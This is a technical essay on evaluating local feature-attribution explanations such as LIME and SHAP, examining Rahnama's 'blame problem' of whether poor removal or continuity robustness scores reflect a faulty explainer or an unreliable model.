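# The Blame Problem: When a Poor Explanation Robustness Score Is the Model's Fault

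## How explanations of single predictions are scored for robustness

Nobody can tell from a modern machine-learning model's parameters why it made a given prediction, so researchers in explainable AI build separate methods that explain predictions one at a time. They compare these methods with numerical scores, many of which measure how much the model's output or the explanation changes when the input is altered. A bad score may come from a poor explanation method or from the model being explained. Rahnama (2023) named this ambiguity the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*.

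Rahnama's example is a photograph of a bird from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, labels the bird an indigo bunting, a small North American songbird. Here x is the photograph, f is the trained model, and f(x) is the probability the model assigns to "indigo bunting". The model counts as a *black-box model* when people study it only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. An *explainer*, g, is a method that produces an explanation g(x) of that one prediction. The explanation is usually an *attribution*, which gives each feature of the input a number that is positive if the feature raised the output, negative if it lowered it, and zero if it made no difference. In a photograph, the features may be single pixels or *superpixels*, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. A sensible-looking attribution for the bunting would give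 large positive numbers to the bird's body and small ones to the background.

### Where the numbers come from

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the black-box model's behaviour around one input. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, makes many variants with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and runs the black-box model on each. It records each variant as a row of data containing the model's output and a one or zero for each superpixel, depending on whether it was kept or greyed. LIME then fits a linear function to the rows, giving more weight to variants close to the original and limiting how many superpixels the function can use. The fitted coefficients are the attribution. If the bunting probability tends to drop sharply when the body is grey, the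 body receives a large coefficient.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. A feature's number is a weighted average of the change in output when that feature joins each possible subset of the others. In an invented example, the bunting probability is 0.10 with both the body and the head missing, 0.70 with the body alone, 0.50 with the head alone and 0.90 with both. The body adds 0.60 when it comes first and 0.40 when it joins the head, so its number is 0.50. The head's number is the average of 0.40 and 0.20, or 0.30. The two numbers sum to 0.80, exactly the difference between the output with both parts and the output with neither. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings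 do not guarantee this. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the output over values that the absent features might have taken or, in a faster approximation, fills in their average values. Because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, much as LIME does but with different weights.

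Gradient maps don't require altered copies of the photograph. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score for "indigo bunting" would change if the pixel changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives. A colour pixel has three, one per colour channel, and the map keeps the largest absolute value. The map therefore shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but not whether the pixel counts for or against the class. Because the computation needs the network's internals, a gradient map is not a black-box explainer in the strict sense, and Rahnama leaves gradient methods out of the taxonomy. Evaluators still grade them with much the same scores.

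### The removal score

Explainers can disagree about the same prediction. On a synthetic dataset with two features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, found LIME and SHAP often inconsistent with each other when both explained a small neural network. A common way to choose between explainers is to take out the features that each one ranks highest and see how far the prediction moves. In Rahnama's version the evaluator proceeds as follows:

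1. Rank the features by their attributions, highest first.
2. Choose a number K and overwrite the top K features with a *replacement value*, something meant to stand for the feature's absence, such as grey pixels or the feature's average over the dataset. Call the altered input x′.
3. Run the model on x′ and compute |f(x′) − f(x)| / |x − x′|.

The score is the distance the output moved divided by the size of the alteration. A high score is good.

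Suppose the bunting photograph consists of four superpixels (body, head, branch and sky) and an explainer ranks them in that order. Each superpixel is 1 when present and 0 when grey, so x is (1, 1, 1, 1). The outputs are the invented ones from above. Greying the body lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.50, and the alteration has length 1, so the removal score at K = 1 is 0.40. A second explainer ranks the branch highest. Greying the branch lowers the output only to 0.88, so this explainer scores 0.02. At K = 2, greying both the body and the head lowers the output to 0.10. The alteration now has length √2, about 1.41, so the first explainer's score is 0.80 / 1.41, or roughly 0.57.

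The same ratio can be used to test unimportant features. The evaluator ranks features from the lowest attribution upwards, replaces the first K and computes the ratio. A low value is good here, because replacing unimportant features should leave the output unchanged. For example, greying the sky might move the output from 0.90 to 0.89, which gives a ratio of 0.01. Rahnama calls the test for important features Importance by Deletion and the test for unimportant features Importance by Preservation.

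Many evaluators track the model's output as features are removed one after another, instead of picking a single K. In an early example, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) overwrote regions of nine by nine pixels with random values, most relevant region first, for 100 steps, replacing 15.7 per cent of each image. It averaged the fall in the class score over the steps and over 5,040 images per dataset, without dividing by the size of the alteration. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) calls the same idea pixel-flipping and reports the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. An insertion curve reverses this deletion process by starting with everything removed and restoring the top-ranked features. Both curves are still standard. *For Those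 Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to give each explainer a single score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two related measures, "comprehensiveness", which is the drop in output when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency", which is the drop when only the top features are kept.

All of these tests need a replacement value, since an image classifier expects a number in every pixel, and the choice of value can determine the result. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that replacing pixels with black favours bright pixels, because they change most. Explanations tuned to such a test often leave out dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog. If the replacement is the dataset average, "removing" a feature that is already at its average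 changes neither the feature nor the output, and Rahnama notes that the feature then appears to have no importance. Greying superpixels also repeats the operation LIME uses to compute its scores, which may give LIME an advantage over a gradient map. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explainers by deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to the replacement value. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean and blurred replacement images, which reduces this dependence but does not eliminate it.

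### The continuity score

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed grading explainers on whether they give similar explanations for similar inputs. The evaluator shifts the input slightly, without removing any features, and compares the explanations before and after.

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

"Near" means within a distance ε of x, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The score is the most the explanation changes per unit of change in the input, so lower is better. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper and Rahnama's both print "argmax" where they should print "max". Argmax would return the neighbour where the ratio is largest, which is an input, not a score. Montavon and colleagues correctly print the maximum, but their version searches over all pairs of inputs, however far apart.

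For example, an explainer might give the two-feature input x = (0.50, 0.20) the attribution g(x) = (0.60, 0.10). At the neighbour (0.53, 0.24) it returns (0.30, 0.50). The input moves by 0.05 and the attribution by 0.50, a ratio of 10. At (0.56, 0.28) it returns (0.60, 0.30), so the input moves by 0.10 and the attribution by 0.20, a ratio of 2. If x had only these two neighbours, its continuity score would be 10 and the argmax would be (0.53, 0.24).

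A real neighbourhood contains too many points to check them all, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched with an optimiser that could try 200 candidates per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. They report the worst case they found, and the true maximum may be higher. They hold that no single value is ideal and use the score only to compare explainers. One search started from a photograph of a bull mastiff and ended at an image that looks almost the same. ResNet's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, while the gradient map changed markedly.

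### Robustness, faithfulness and plausibility

Rahnama classes both scores as measures of "robustness", but much of the field does not. Quantus, a popular software toolkit for grading explanations, sorts its measures into six groups and keeps faithfulness separate from robustness. The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) adopts the same division. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses Quantus, so it tests faithfulness with pixel-flipping and robustness with maximum sensitivity, a close relative of the continuity score. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) uses "sensitivity" as another word for the robustness of attributions. Hsieh and colleagues define "robustness" differently, as the size of the smallest change, confined to a chosen set of features, that flips the model's prediction.

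Below, "removal score" and "continuity score" refer to the two grades defined above, and "robustness score" refers to either of them, as in Rahnama. "Faithfulness" refers only to the property that evaluators hope to measure, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* observes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. Calling a removal score "faithfulness" therefore makes it look more conclusive than it is.

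Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Montavon and colleagues describe an older kind of image classifier that recognised horses mostly by a copyright tag that happened to appear on many of the horse photographs. A faithful attribution for this classifier highlights the tag, even though that looks absurd. Highlighting the horse would look right but misdescribe the model. Likewise, if ResNet had recognised the bunting by the leaves around it, a faithful attribution would have to highlight the leaves. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, and imagine a judge who relies on one when weighing a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

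### The model as oracle

The removal score depends explicitly on the model. After greying out the bunting's body, the evaluator uses the model's output on the altered image, f(x′), to judge whether the body mattered to the prediction. Rahnama calls the model in this role an *oracle*, meaning that the evaluator accepts its output on altered inputs as correct. Samek and colleagues say they judge heatmaps by the classifier's output rather than trying to imitate human judgment.

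The formula for the continuity score doesn't include the model f, but the score depends on f through g. To explain the shifted photograph x′, LIME greys out parts of x′ and runs the model on the results, SHAP runs the model on subsets of the features of x′, and a gradient map differentiates the model at x′. An explainer that tracks the model closely will therefore produce explanations that jump wherever the model's behaviour jumps near x. Some versions of the score also use the model to select which neighbours to compare with x. The version in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) counts a neighbour only if the model gives it the same label as x.

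Evaluators cannot check an attribution against the correct one, because for a black-box model nobody knows the correct one. Rahnama remarks that if researchers could extract it, they would have no reason to call the model a black box. Human raters cannot settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation, and raters measure plausibility instead. Outside controlled tests on models whose workings the evaluator already knows, such as those in *XAI-Units* (2025), the main evidence about what a model computes is therefore its own behaviour. Evaluators can run any model on altered inputs, whatever the kind of data, which helps to explain why these scores are so widely used. But the quality of this evidence depends on how the model behaves on those inputs, and Montavon and colleagues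 were already advising evaluators in 2017 to keep altered images close to real ones so that the network would go on working reliably as features were removed.

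## The argument that the model may deserve the blame

Rahnama argues in running prose that the model can be an unreliable oracle. In steps, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A robustness score depends on the model's output on altered inputs.
2. On an altered input, the model's output can be wrong, and the model can give it with high confidence.
3. The score does not reveal when this has happened.
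4. So a poor score does not by itself show that the explainer is at fault.

A poor score here means a low removal score for features ranked important, or a high continuity score.

### The bird and the decision boundary

Rahnama uses the indigo bunting photograph to illustrate the removal score. Suppose LIME correctly gives large attributions to the superpixels covering the bird's body. The evaluator masks those superpixels and runs ResNet again, but ResNet still classifies the picture as a bird. The evaluator concludes that the body did not matter much and that LIME was wrong to rank it highly. Rahnama argues that LIME was right and ResNet was an inaccurate oracle.

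The example shows how a correct attribution and a poor score could occur together, which is enough for the argument. It does not show that they did so here, because LIME's correctness is only assumed. Rahnama also gives no probabilities for the masked image, and a label can stay on top even when its probability falls sharply. In the invented example used earlier, "indigo bunting" could easily remain the top label after the body is greyed, yet LIME would get a respectable removal score of 0.40. The wording also moves between the label "indigo bunting" and the broader class "bird". If ResNet had switched to another species, the bunting probability would have collapsed and LIME would have scored well. The caption credits the picture to *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Akhavan Rahnama and Boström, 2019), but that paper's image experiments used Inception V3 rather than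 ResNet, and its figures show no bird. One can also argue that ResNet was right, since what remains of the photograph may still show a bird.

Rahnama illustrates the problem with the continuity score using an input close to the model's decision boundary, the line in feature space where the predicted class changes. The evaluator makes nearby copies of the input by adding random noise. The model's output changes a lot among the copies, the explanations change with it, and the explainer gets a poor score. Rahnama argues that the model is to blame because it does not satisfy the Lipschitz condition around the input, which requires some constant L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input.

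Taken literally, that diagnosis is wrong for most neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues, whom Rahnama names as the source of the example, note that common networks consist of layers that satisfy the condition. The defensible claim is that L is large, so the output can change a lot over a short distance. Being near a boundary does not guarantee a large L. In a logistic regression on one feature with a weight of 1, moving the feature by 0.1 changes the predicted probability by at most 0.025, even if the label flips.

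Agarwal and colleagues' own example supports the argument better than Rahnama's. They trained a small network on a toy dataset with two classes and added noise to test points. Every noisy copy kept its original's label, but the network's internal representations of some copies were far from the original's and close to those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes. Their rule that neighbours must have the same label would keep all of these copies, but it would exclude any copy that crossed the boundary in Rahnama's example.

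The boundary example also doesn't fit premise 2 well. With two classes, a prediction near the boundary has a probability near one half, so the model is not confident, and a label change there isn't necessarily an error. For the continuity score, the argument needs to assume instead that the model may behave very differently on two inputs that look alike. When it does, a faithful explanation must change too, and the evaluator will count that change against the explainer.

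### Whether the premises hold

Premise 1 is true of the removal score by definition, because the formula includes f(x′). It is true of the continuity score only when the explainer uses the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) compared explainers with a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that ranks a photograph's pixels the same way whatever the model. If a method like that gives unstable explanations, the model cannot be the cause.

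Premise 2 is only that the model's output *can* be wrong. How often it is wrong depends on the model and the alteration. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, thought the risk was probably smaller for linear and logistic models, which are too simple for removing a feature to cause strange interactions. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström measured how far LIME's altered inputs depart from ordinary ones, using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. For newsgroup posts, samples of 20 were enough to distinguish the altered copies from similar training posts in all 717 cases. For ImageNet photographs, samples of five were enough in all 188 cases reported. But each photograph's altered copies were compared with other photographs from the same class, and copies of a single picture would differ from those even if every copy looked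 natural. Showing that an input is unfamiliar also shows only that an error is more likely, not that one has occurred.

The words "with high confidence" matter because, if a model's confidence fell whenever an input was unfamiliar, evaluators could treat low confidence as a warning. But *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) cites an argument that explainers should not rely on a network's confidence, because it does not reflect the network's uncertainty.

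Premise 3 is a matter of arithmetic. If masking the body lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.88, the drop is 0.02 whether the model never used the body or used it but responded erratically to the mask. Averaging over thousands of images reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as a tendency to treat grey patches as background. Evaluators may still find the cause with further tests, which is consistent with the conclusion because it concerns only what the score shows by itself.

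### What follows from a failed test

The conclusion follows from the premises, and its form is familiar from the philosophy of science. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment in physics never tests one hypothesis in isolation. Physicists derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, including some about their instruments. If the prediction fails, they learn that something in the set is false, but not what. The removal score has the same structure. An evaluator can expect a high score only if four things are true:

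- The explainer gave the highest ranks to the features on which the model relied most.
- The model's output on the altered input is a reliable guide to what it relied on in the original.
- The replacement value takes away the feature's information and adds nothing of its own.
- The measure, including the choice of K, picks up the change that matters.

A low score shows that at least one of these is false. The explainer may have been wrong about the bunting's body. Or the replacement value may have failed to remove the information, since superpixels tend to follow edges and a grey patch over the body may keep the bird's outline. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) could make any of three explainers score best by changing how they altered the text.

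The measure can also hide a change. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.990 looks negligible, but it is a drop of a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, on the log-odds scale, where a logistic model adds up its evidence. Continuity scores depend on the measure too. If an attribution halves from (0.60, 0.10) to (0.30, 0.05), it moves by about 0.30 in Euclidean distance, but the ranking of the features stays the same.

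In one sentence Rahnama goes further and calls it "equally probable" that the model is giving wrong predictions with high certainty. Rahnama does not count how often this happens. The argument shows only that a poor score leaves the source of the fault undetermined, so it cannot establish that the model is at fault half the time, or usually. Such a claim could be true for one model and replacement value and false for another.

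The difference matters because a poor score can be strong evidence without being proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the explainers under test are bad and that bad explainers score poorly 80 per cent of the time. Good explainers sometimes score poorly too, because the model or another part of the test fails. If good explainers score poorly 10 per cent of the time, then among 100 explainers 40 bad ones and 5 good ones score poorly, and an explainer with a poor score has an 89 per cent chance of being bad. If they score poorly 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 57 per cent. It falls to 50 per cent only when good explainers score poorly as often as bad ones, and a poor score then carries no information. With these starting odds, "equally probable" is correct only in that last case, and neither the bird example nor the boundary example shows that good explainers score poorly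 that often.

### Good scores that the explainer has not earned

Rahnama's definition of the blame problem mentions only poor performance, but the same ambiguity affects good scores. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the output may fall after a removal simply because the network never saw such an image in training. Suppose a grey block in the sky lowered the bunting probability from 0.90 to 0.40 for this reason. An explainer that wrongly ranked the sky first would get a removal score of 0.50 and beat the explainer that correctly ranked the body first, which scored 0.40.

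Hooker and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the pictures, and much of the original network's drop in accuracy probably occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar. The gap between the original and new networks measures the original's error only roughly, because the new networks may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored. Still, removing pixels according to a random ranking, which contains no information about the model, cut accuracy almost to zero. A model that became suitably unsure on unfamiliar inputs would not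 solve this problem, because its probabilities would fall whatever the evaluator removed.

In another experiment, Hooker and colleagues set out to show that a completely wrong ranking can earn a good score. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model by least squares. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they kept the original model, but when they retrained it after each removal, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

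The example is less clear than it looks, because all 16 features contained the same source of noise. A least-squares model will generally give weight to the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones, so it does use them. The ranking is the worst possible account of which features carry information about the label, but a faithful explanation has to describe what the model computes. The ranking is not the worst possible account of that, so some of the drop in accuracy was deserved.

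Explanations can still get undeserved good scores when the model is retrained. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed attribution maps without consulting the model or the data, so the processing could not have added any information about the model. The processed maps often scored better in removal tests with retraining, which Song and colleagues attribute to a bias in favour of blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing alone brought the results of its proposed explainer's maps level with those of two competitors whose maps were already smooth.

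A perfect continuity score is even easier to get without explaining the model well. An explainer that returned the same attribution for every input would score zero, the best possible result, while revealing nothing about the model.

### Synthetic data, randomised models and human studies

Rahnama argues that the blame problem also affects three other ways of grading explainers. The only tests that avoid it are those that derive the correct attribution from a simple, transparent model, and Rahnama prefers these.

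The argument is strongest for tests on synthetic data. In these tests, researchers generate data by a known rule, train a black-box model on them, and check whether the explainer picks out the features in the rule. But the model may have learned something else. In Rahnama's example, the rule makes the horizontal feature irrelevant to one cluster of data, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary uses that feature to separate the cluster from others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) report a clearer case in *AttributionLab*. They designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label, but a network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. An explainer that correctly ignored the centre would have received a lower score.

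Unlike in the bird example, the error here is in the evaluator's answer key. The evaluator does not ask the model to judge altered inputs, and a network with perfect accuracy has made no mistake on the task.

The extension is weakest for model randomisation. In the version that Rahnama takes from *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, the evaluator replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and sees whether the explanations change. If they stay the same, they probably do not depend on what the network learned. Rahnama objects that the randomised network may still make meaningful predictions, and cites research in which networks memorised random labels or learned useful patterns from corrupted ones. But those networks kept their trained weights, so the findings are little evidence about a network whose trained weights are gone. The objection has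 more force when the evaluator randomises only one layer. In either case, the evaluator can check directly by running the randomised network on ordinary test data to see whether it still works.

Some explainers are plainly at fault themselves. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* found that certain methods, which alter the backward pass to aggregate positive contributions, do not depend on the weights of the higher layers. Randomising those layers therefore leaves their explanations unchanged, however much the predictions change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) still lists plausible-looking maps from randomised networks among the failures of explanation methods.

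In one of the two kinds of human study Rahnama considers, people see an explanation and try to predict the model's output. They may do badly because they know little about the task or the model, rather than because the explanation is poor. This is a real difficulty, but it does not make the model an unreliable oracle, because the model's actual output is by definition the right answer when the task is to predict it. A control group that saw no explanations would help show how much people could predict from prior knowledge.

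In the other kind of evaluation, researchers compare the explanation with the reasons people would give. The objection holds here because this comparison measures plausibility, and the model may not reason as people do. Ju and colleagues raise the same objection after finding that a reading-comprehension model often kept its answer when they blanked out the question.

### Earlier statements of the problem

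The central idea of the blame problem is older than 2023, and Rahnama's bibliography includes several works that contain it. Rahnama nevertheless reports knowing of no earlier study that highlighted the problem, and mentions only a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko as having partly addressed the limits of robustness scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues stated this argument for the removal score in 2017. They reported that no empirical evaluation they could think of could distinguish between artefacts of altering the data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. These are all the parts of the joint test except the choice of measure. They therefore derived a new explainer, integrated gradients, from axioms instead of relying on such evaluations. Hooker and colleagues used much the same argument in 2018 to justify retraining the model. Rahnama cites both papers and describes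 retraining as an attempt to reduce the problem of the oracle's uncertain predictions, but does not credit either paper with the general argument.

The continuity score also has precedents. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) gave an illustration similar to Rahnama's boundary example, in which a small shift near a bend in the decision boundary turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical, and a gradient-based explanation turns with it. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* concluded in 2018 that new explainers would not be enough and that models had to improve.

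Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked in the same year whether an explainer should be robust when the model is not, and answered that it depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see every influence on the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation limited to the features the model uses consistently, so the explainer may have to be *more* robust than the model. If so, an explainer that follows an erratic model deserves part of its poor score, even though the instability began in the model. Rahnama does not consider this possibility.

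The closest precedent is by Ju and colleagues, whom Rahnama does not cite. In 2021 they wrote that attributions may change between similar inputs because the model's reasoning has changed, rather than because the attribution method is unreliable. They added that checking whether the predicted label stays the same is a weak safeguard, since a two-class model that reasoned at random would still give the same label half the time. Agarwal and colleagues, whom Rahnama does cite, objected in 2022 that the existing continuity score assumes the model behaves similarly on similar inputs.

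Rahnama adds the name "blame problem" and tries to trace one ambiguity through most of the ways researchers grade explainers. Researchers have not agreed on whether the explainer or the model is at fault. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) found that some studies attribute unstable explanations to the explainer and others to the model, and they cite one paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola for both views.

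## What it means for the model to be wrong

The blame problem arises only if a model's output on an altered input can be wrong. A strong objection is that an explanation should describe the model, so whatever the model outputs is the fact to be explained. If ResNet still outputs "bird" when the bird's body is grey, that is how ResNet responds to such a picture, and the output cannot be a mistake about ResNet's own behaviour. The best support for this view comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* treat a model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output, and stress that the output is a property of the system, not of the outside world. Rahnama agrees that explanations must be true to the model rather than to the data, which leaves it unclear what standard the model's "wrongful predictions" fail to meet.

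The objection is right that f(x′) is always the true value of f at x′. But evaluators use that value as evidence about the original prediction, and a true value can be misleading evidence. People may call a model wrong because it mislabels an input, because its output is a poor substitute for the quantity the evaluator wanted, or because its output changes erratically between similar inputs.

### Mislabelling, substitution and erratic change

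A model *mislabels* an input when its output is false, as when ResNet calls an indigo bunting a jay. An explainer can still explain that output faithfully. If the blue feathers produced the label "jay", a faithful attribution gives the feathers large values, and it is especially useful because the label is wrong. Mislabelling does not affect robustness scores, because neither formula uses the true label. It does matter in some related tests, such as those by Hooker and colleagues, which tracked accuracy and so depended on the true labels.

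A *substitution error* concerns what the model would output without the removed information. Most models cannot be run without it, because they need a value for every feature. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) therefore defines a *subset extension* of the model f as a second function, F, that depends only on the features in a subset S and agrees with f when all the features are present. This definition fixes F only on complete inputs, so one model has many subset extensions. Setting the missing features to zero gives one, replacing them with grey pixels gives another, and averaging over values from the data gives a third. Blurring does not give a subset extension, because a blurred image still depends on the features that the evaluator meant to remove. A large object such as a mountain, for example, can still be visible after blurring. A substitution error occurs when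 f(x′) differs from the F that the evaluator had in mind.

A model can produce substitution errors without mislabelling anything. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generated data points with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the points, all 20 features lay close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five features lay close to the opposite value from the other 15. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, identified the outliers with 100 per cent accuracy. To compute SHAP-style attributions, Frye and colleagues kept some features of a point and copied the rest from a random point in the data. About half the time the second point came from the opposite cluster, so the spliced point mixed values near 0 with values near 1. The forest's output correctly reflected that this point was unusual, but it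 was a poor guide to what the forest would output from the kept features alone. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest attributions. By that standard, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data contained very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level.

*Erratic change* is a fault in how a model treats a pair of inputs. For example, two photographs look alike, but the model gives them sharply different outputs, or gives them the same output while relying on different features. Each output is the true value of f and may even be the right label, but the model violates an expectation about how it should treat similar inputs. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) states that we normally assume a model processes neighbouring inputs in similar ways, especially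 when they lead to the same output. This expectation comes from outside the model, because measurements have limited precision and, outside a few chaotic systems, similar things usually behave alike for similar reasons.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn this expectation into a criterion for explainers. A robust explainer gives similar explanations for similar input-output pairs and distinct explanations for distinct pairs. Because the pair includes the output, an explainer meets the criterion if its explanation changes when the output jumps. One that gave the same explanation on both sides of the jump would fail, and would hide a weakness in the model. The criterion works less well when the output stays the same but the computation behind it changes. The two bull mastiff photographs from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had almost the same probability, so they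 count as similar pairs, and the gradient map fails the criterion. But a gradient can change a lot while the output barely changes, and if that happened here, the map was accurate for both photographs.

### Three models that all output "bird"

The bird example shows how much depends on telling these errors apart. Let B mean that the bird's body is visible, K that the leafy background is visible, and G that there is a grey patch somewhere in the picture. (K no longer stands for the number of removed features.) In the original photograph B and K are true and G is false. Three imaginary models use different rules:

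- Model 1 outputs "bird" if K is true.
- Model 2 outputs "bird" if B or K is true.
- Model 3 outputs "bird" if B or G is true.

| Picture | B | K | G | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | no | bird | bird | bird |
| Body greyed | no | yes | yes | bird | bird | bird |
| Background greyed | yes | no | yes | not bird | bird | bird |
| Both greyed | no | no | yes | not bird | not bird | bird |
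| Body filled in with leaves, no grey | no | yes | no | bird | bird | not bird |

Greying out the body doesn't change the output of any of the three models, so an explainer that identifies only the body gets a removal score of zero for each. However, the explainer should be judged differently in each case.

The explainer is wrong about model 1, which never uses the body, so the score of zero is fair. For model 2 the explainer is incomplete, because the body is enough to produce the label but so is the background. Greying out the body correctly shows that model 2 would still output "bird" without it, but a score of zero overstates the explainer's error. An explainer that named only the background would also score zero, and so would one that gave both equal credit if the evaluator removed only one of them. The weakness is that the evaluator removes one feature at a time.

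For model 3 the explainer is right. The original photograph contains no grey patch, so the body alone produces the label. The model gives the same label after the body is greyed out only because the grey patch also produces it. Of the three models, only this one is what Rahnama calls an inaccurate oracle. The published picture does not show which of the three ResNet resembles.

Model 3 is very similar to a hypothetical in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), in which a classifier tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog". A network trained on ordinary photographs has seen few grey patches or scattered black pixels, so its training does little to determine what it does with them. How often real networks stay confident on such inputs has to be measured.

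The last three rows of the table separate the models. Greying the background identifies model 1, and either of the other two tests then distinguishes model 2 from model 3. But an evaluator with a real network doesn't have a short list of candidate models. Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, which allows 256 possible rules. The table covers only five of the eight combinations, so eight different rules fit each column. For example, the outputs of model 3 also fit the rule "B and K together, or G", and an explainer that named only the body would be incomplete for that rule.

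Rahnama's choice of LIME as the innocent explainer is also a problem. For model 3, all of LIME's greyed variants contain a grey patch, so the output is always "bird" and LIME gives both the body and the background a coefficient of zero. The body deserves all the credit here, but LIME cannot give it any because it depends on the same substitution as the removal score. An explainer that correctly names the body would have to work differently. Rahnama's scenario, in which LIME ranks the body highly and greying it makes little difference, fits model 2 better, and in that case the model has made no error.

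Janzing and colleagues point out that one must specify what a feature should have been instead before saying how far it is responsible for an output. In model 3, the body has no effect on the output when compared with a grey patch, but it determines the output when compared with more leaves. Both statements are true of the model, and the substitution error comes from testing the first contrast when the second is of interest. So one can accept the opening objection, that a model is never wrong about itself, and still hold that the score is wrong about the explainer. It also follows that blaming the model is only one way to describe a substitution error, since one could equally blame the evaluator for using grey.

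### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose the birds in every photograph sit among leaves, and leaves never appear without a bird. Then B and K always agree, G is always false, and the three models give identical outputs on all the data, so accuracy cannot show which rule a network has learned. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) criticises earlier evaluations for overlooking this. In one of them, researchers built a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, found that the model was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, and concluded that the correct attribution should cover only the background.

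Whether the three models should receive different explanations is the subject of a long-running dispute about Shapley values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe it as a choice between two ways of filling in the features outside a subset S:

- Interventional: average f over values of the missing features drawn from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are, or E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
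- Observational: average f only over data points that match the known features, or E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference between the observational and interventional methods with a model that does not use its second feature, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. Under the observational method, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Each feature therefore receives 0.25, even though the model does not use x₂. Under the interventional method, x₁ receives 0.5 and x₂ receives 0.

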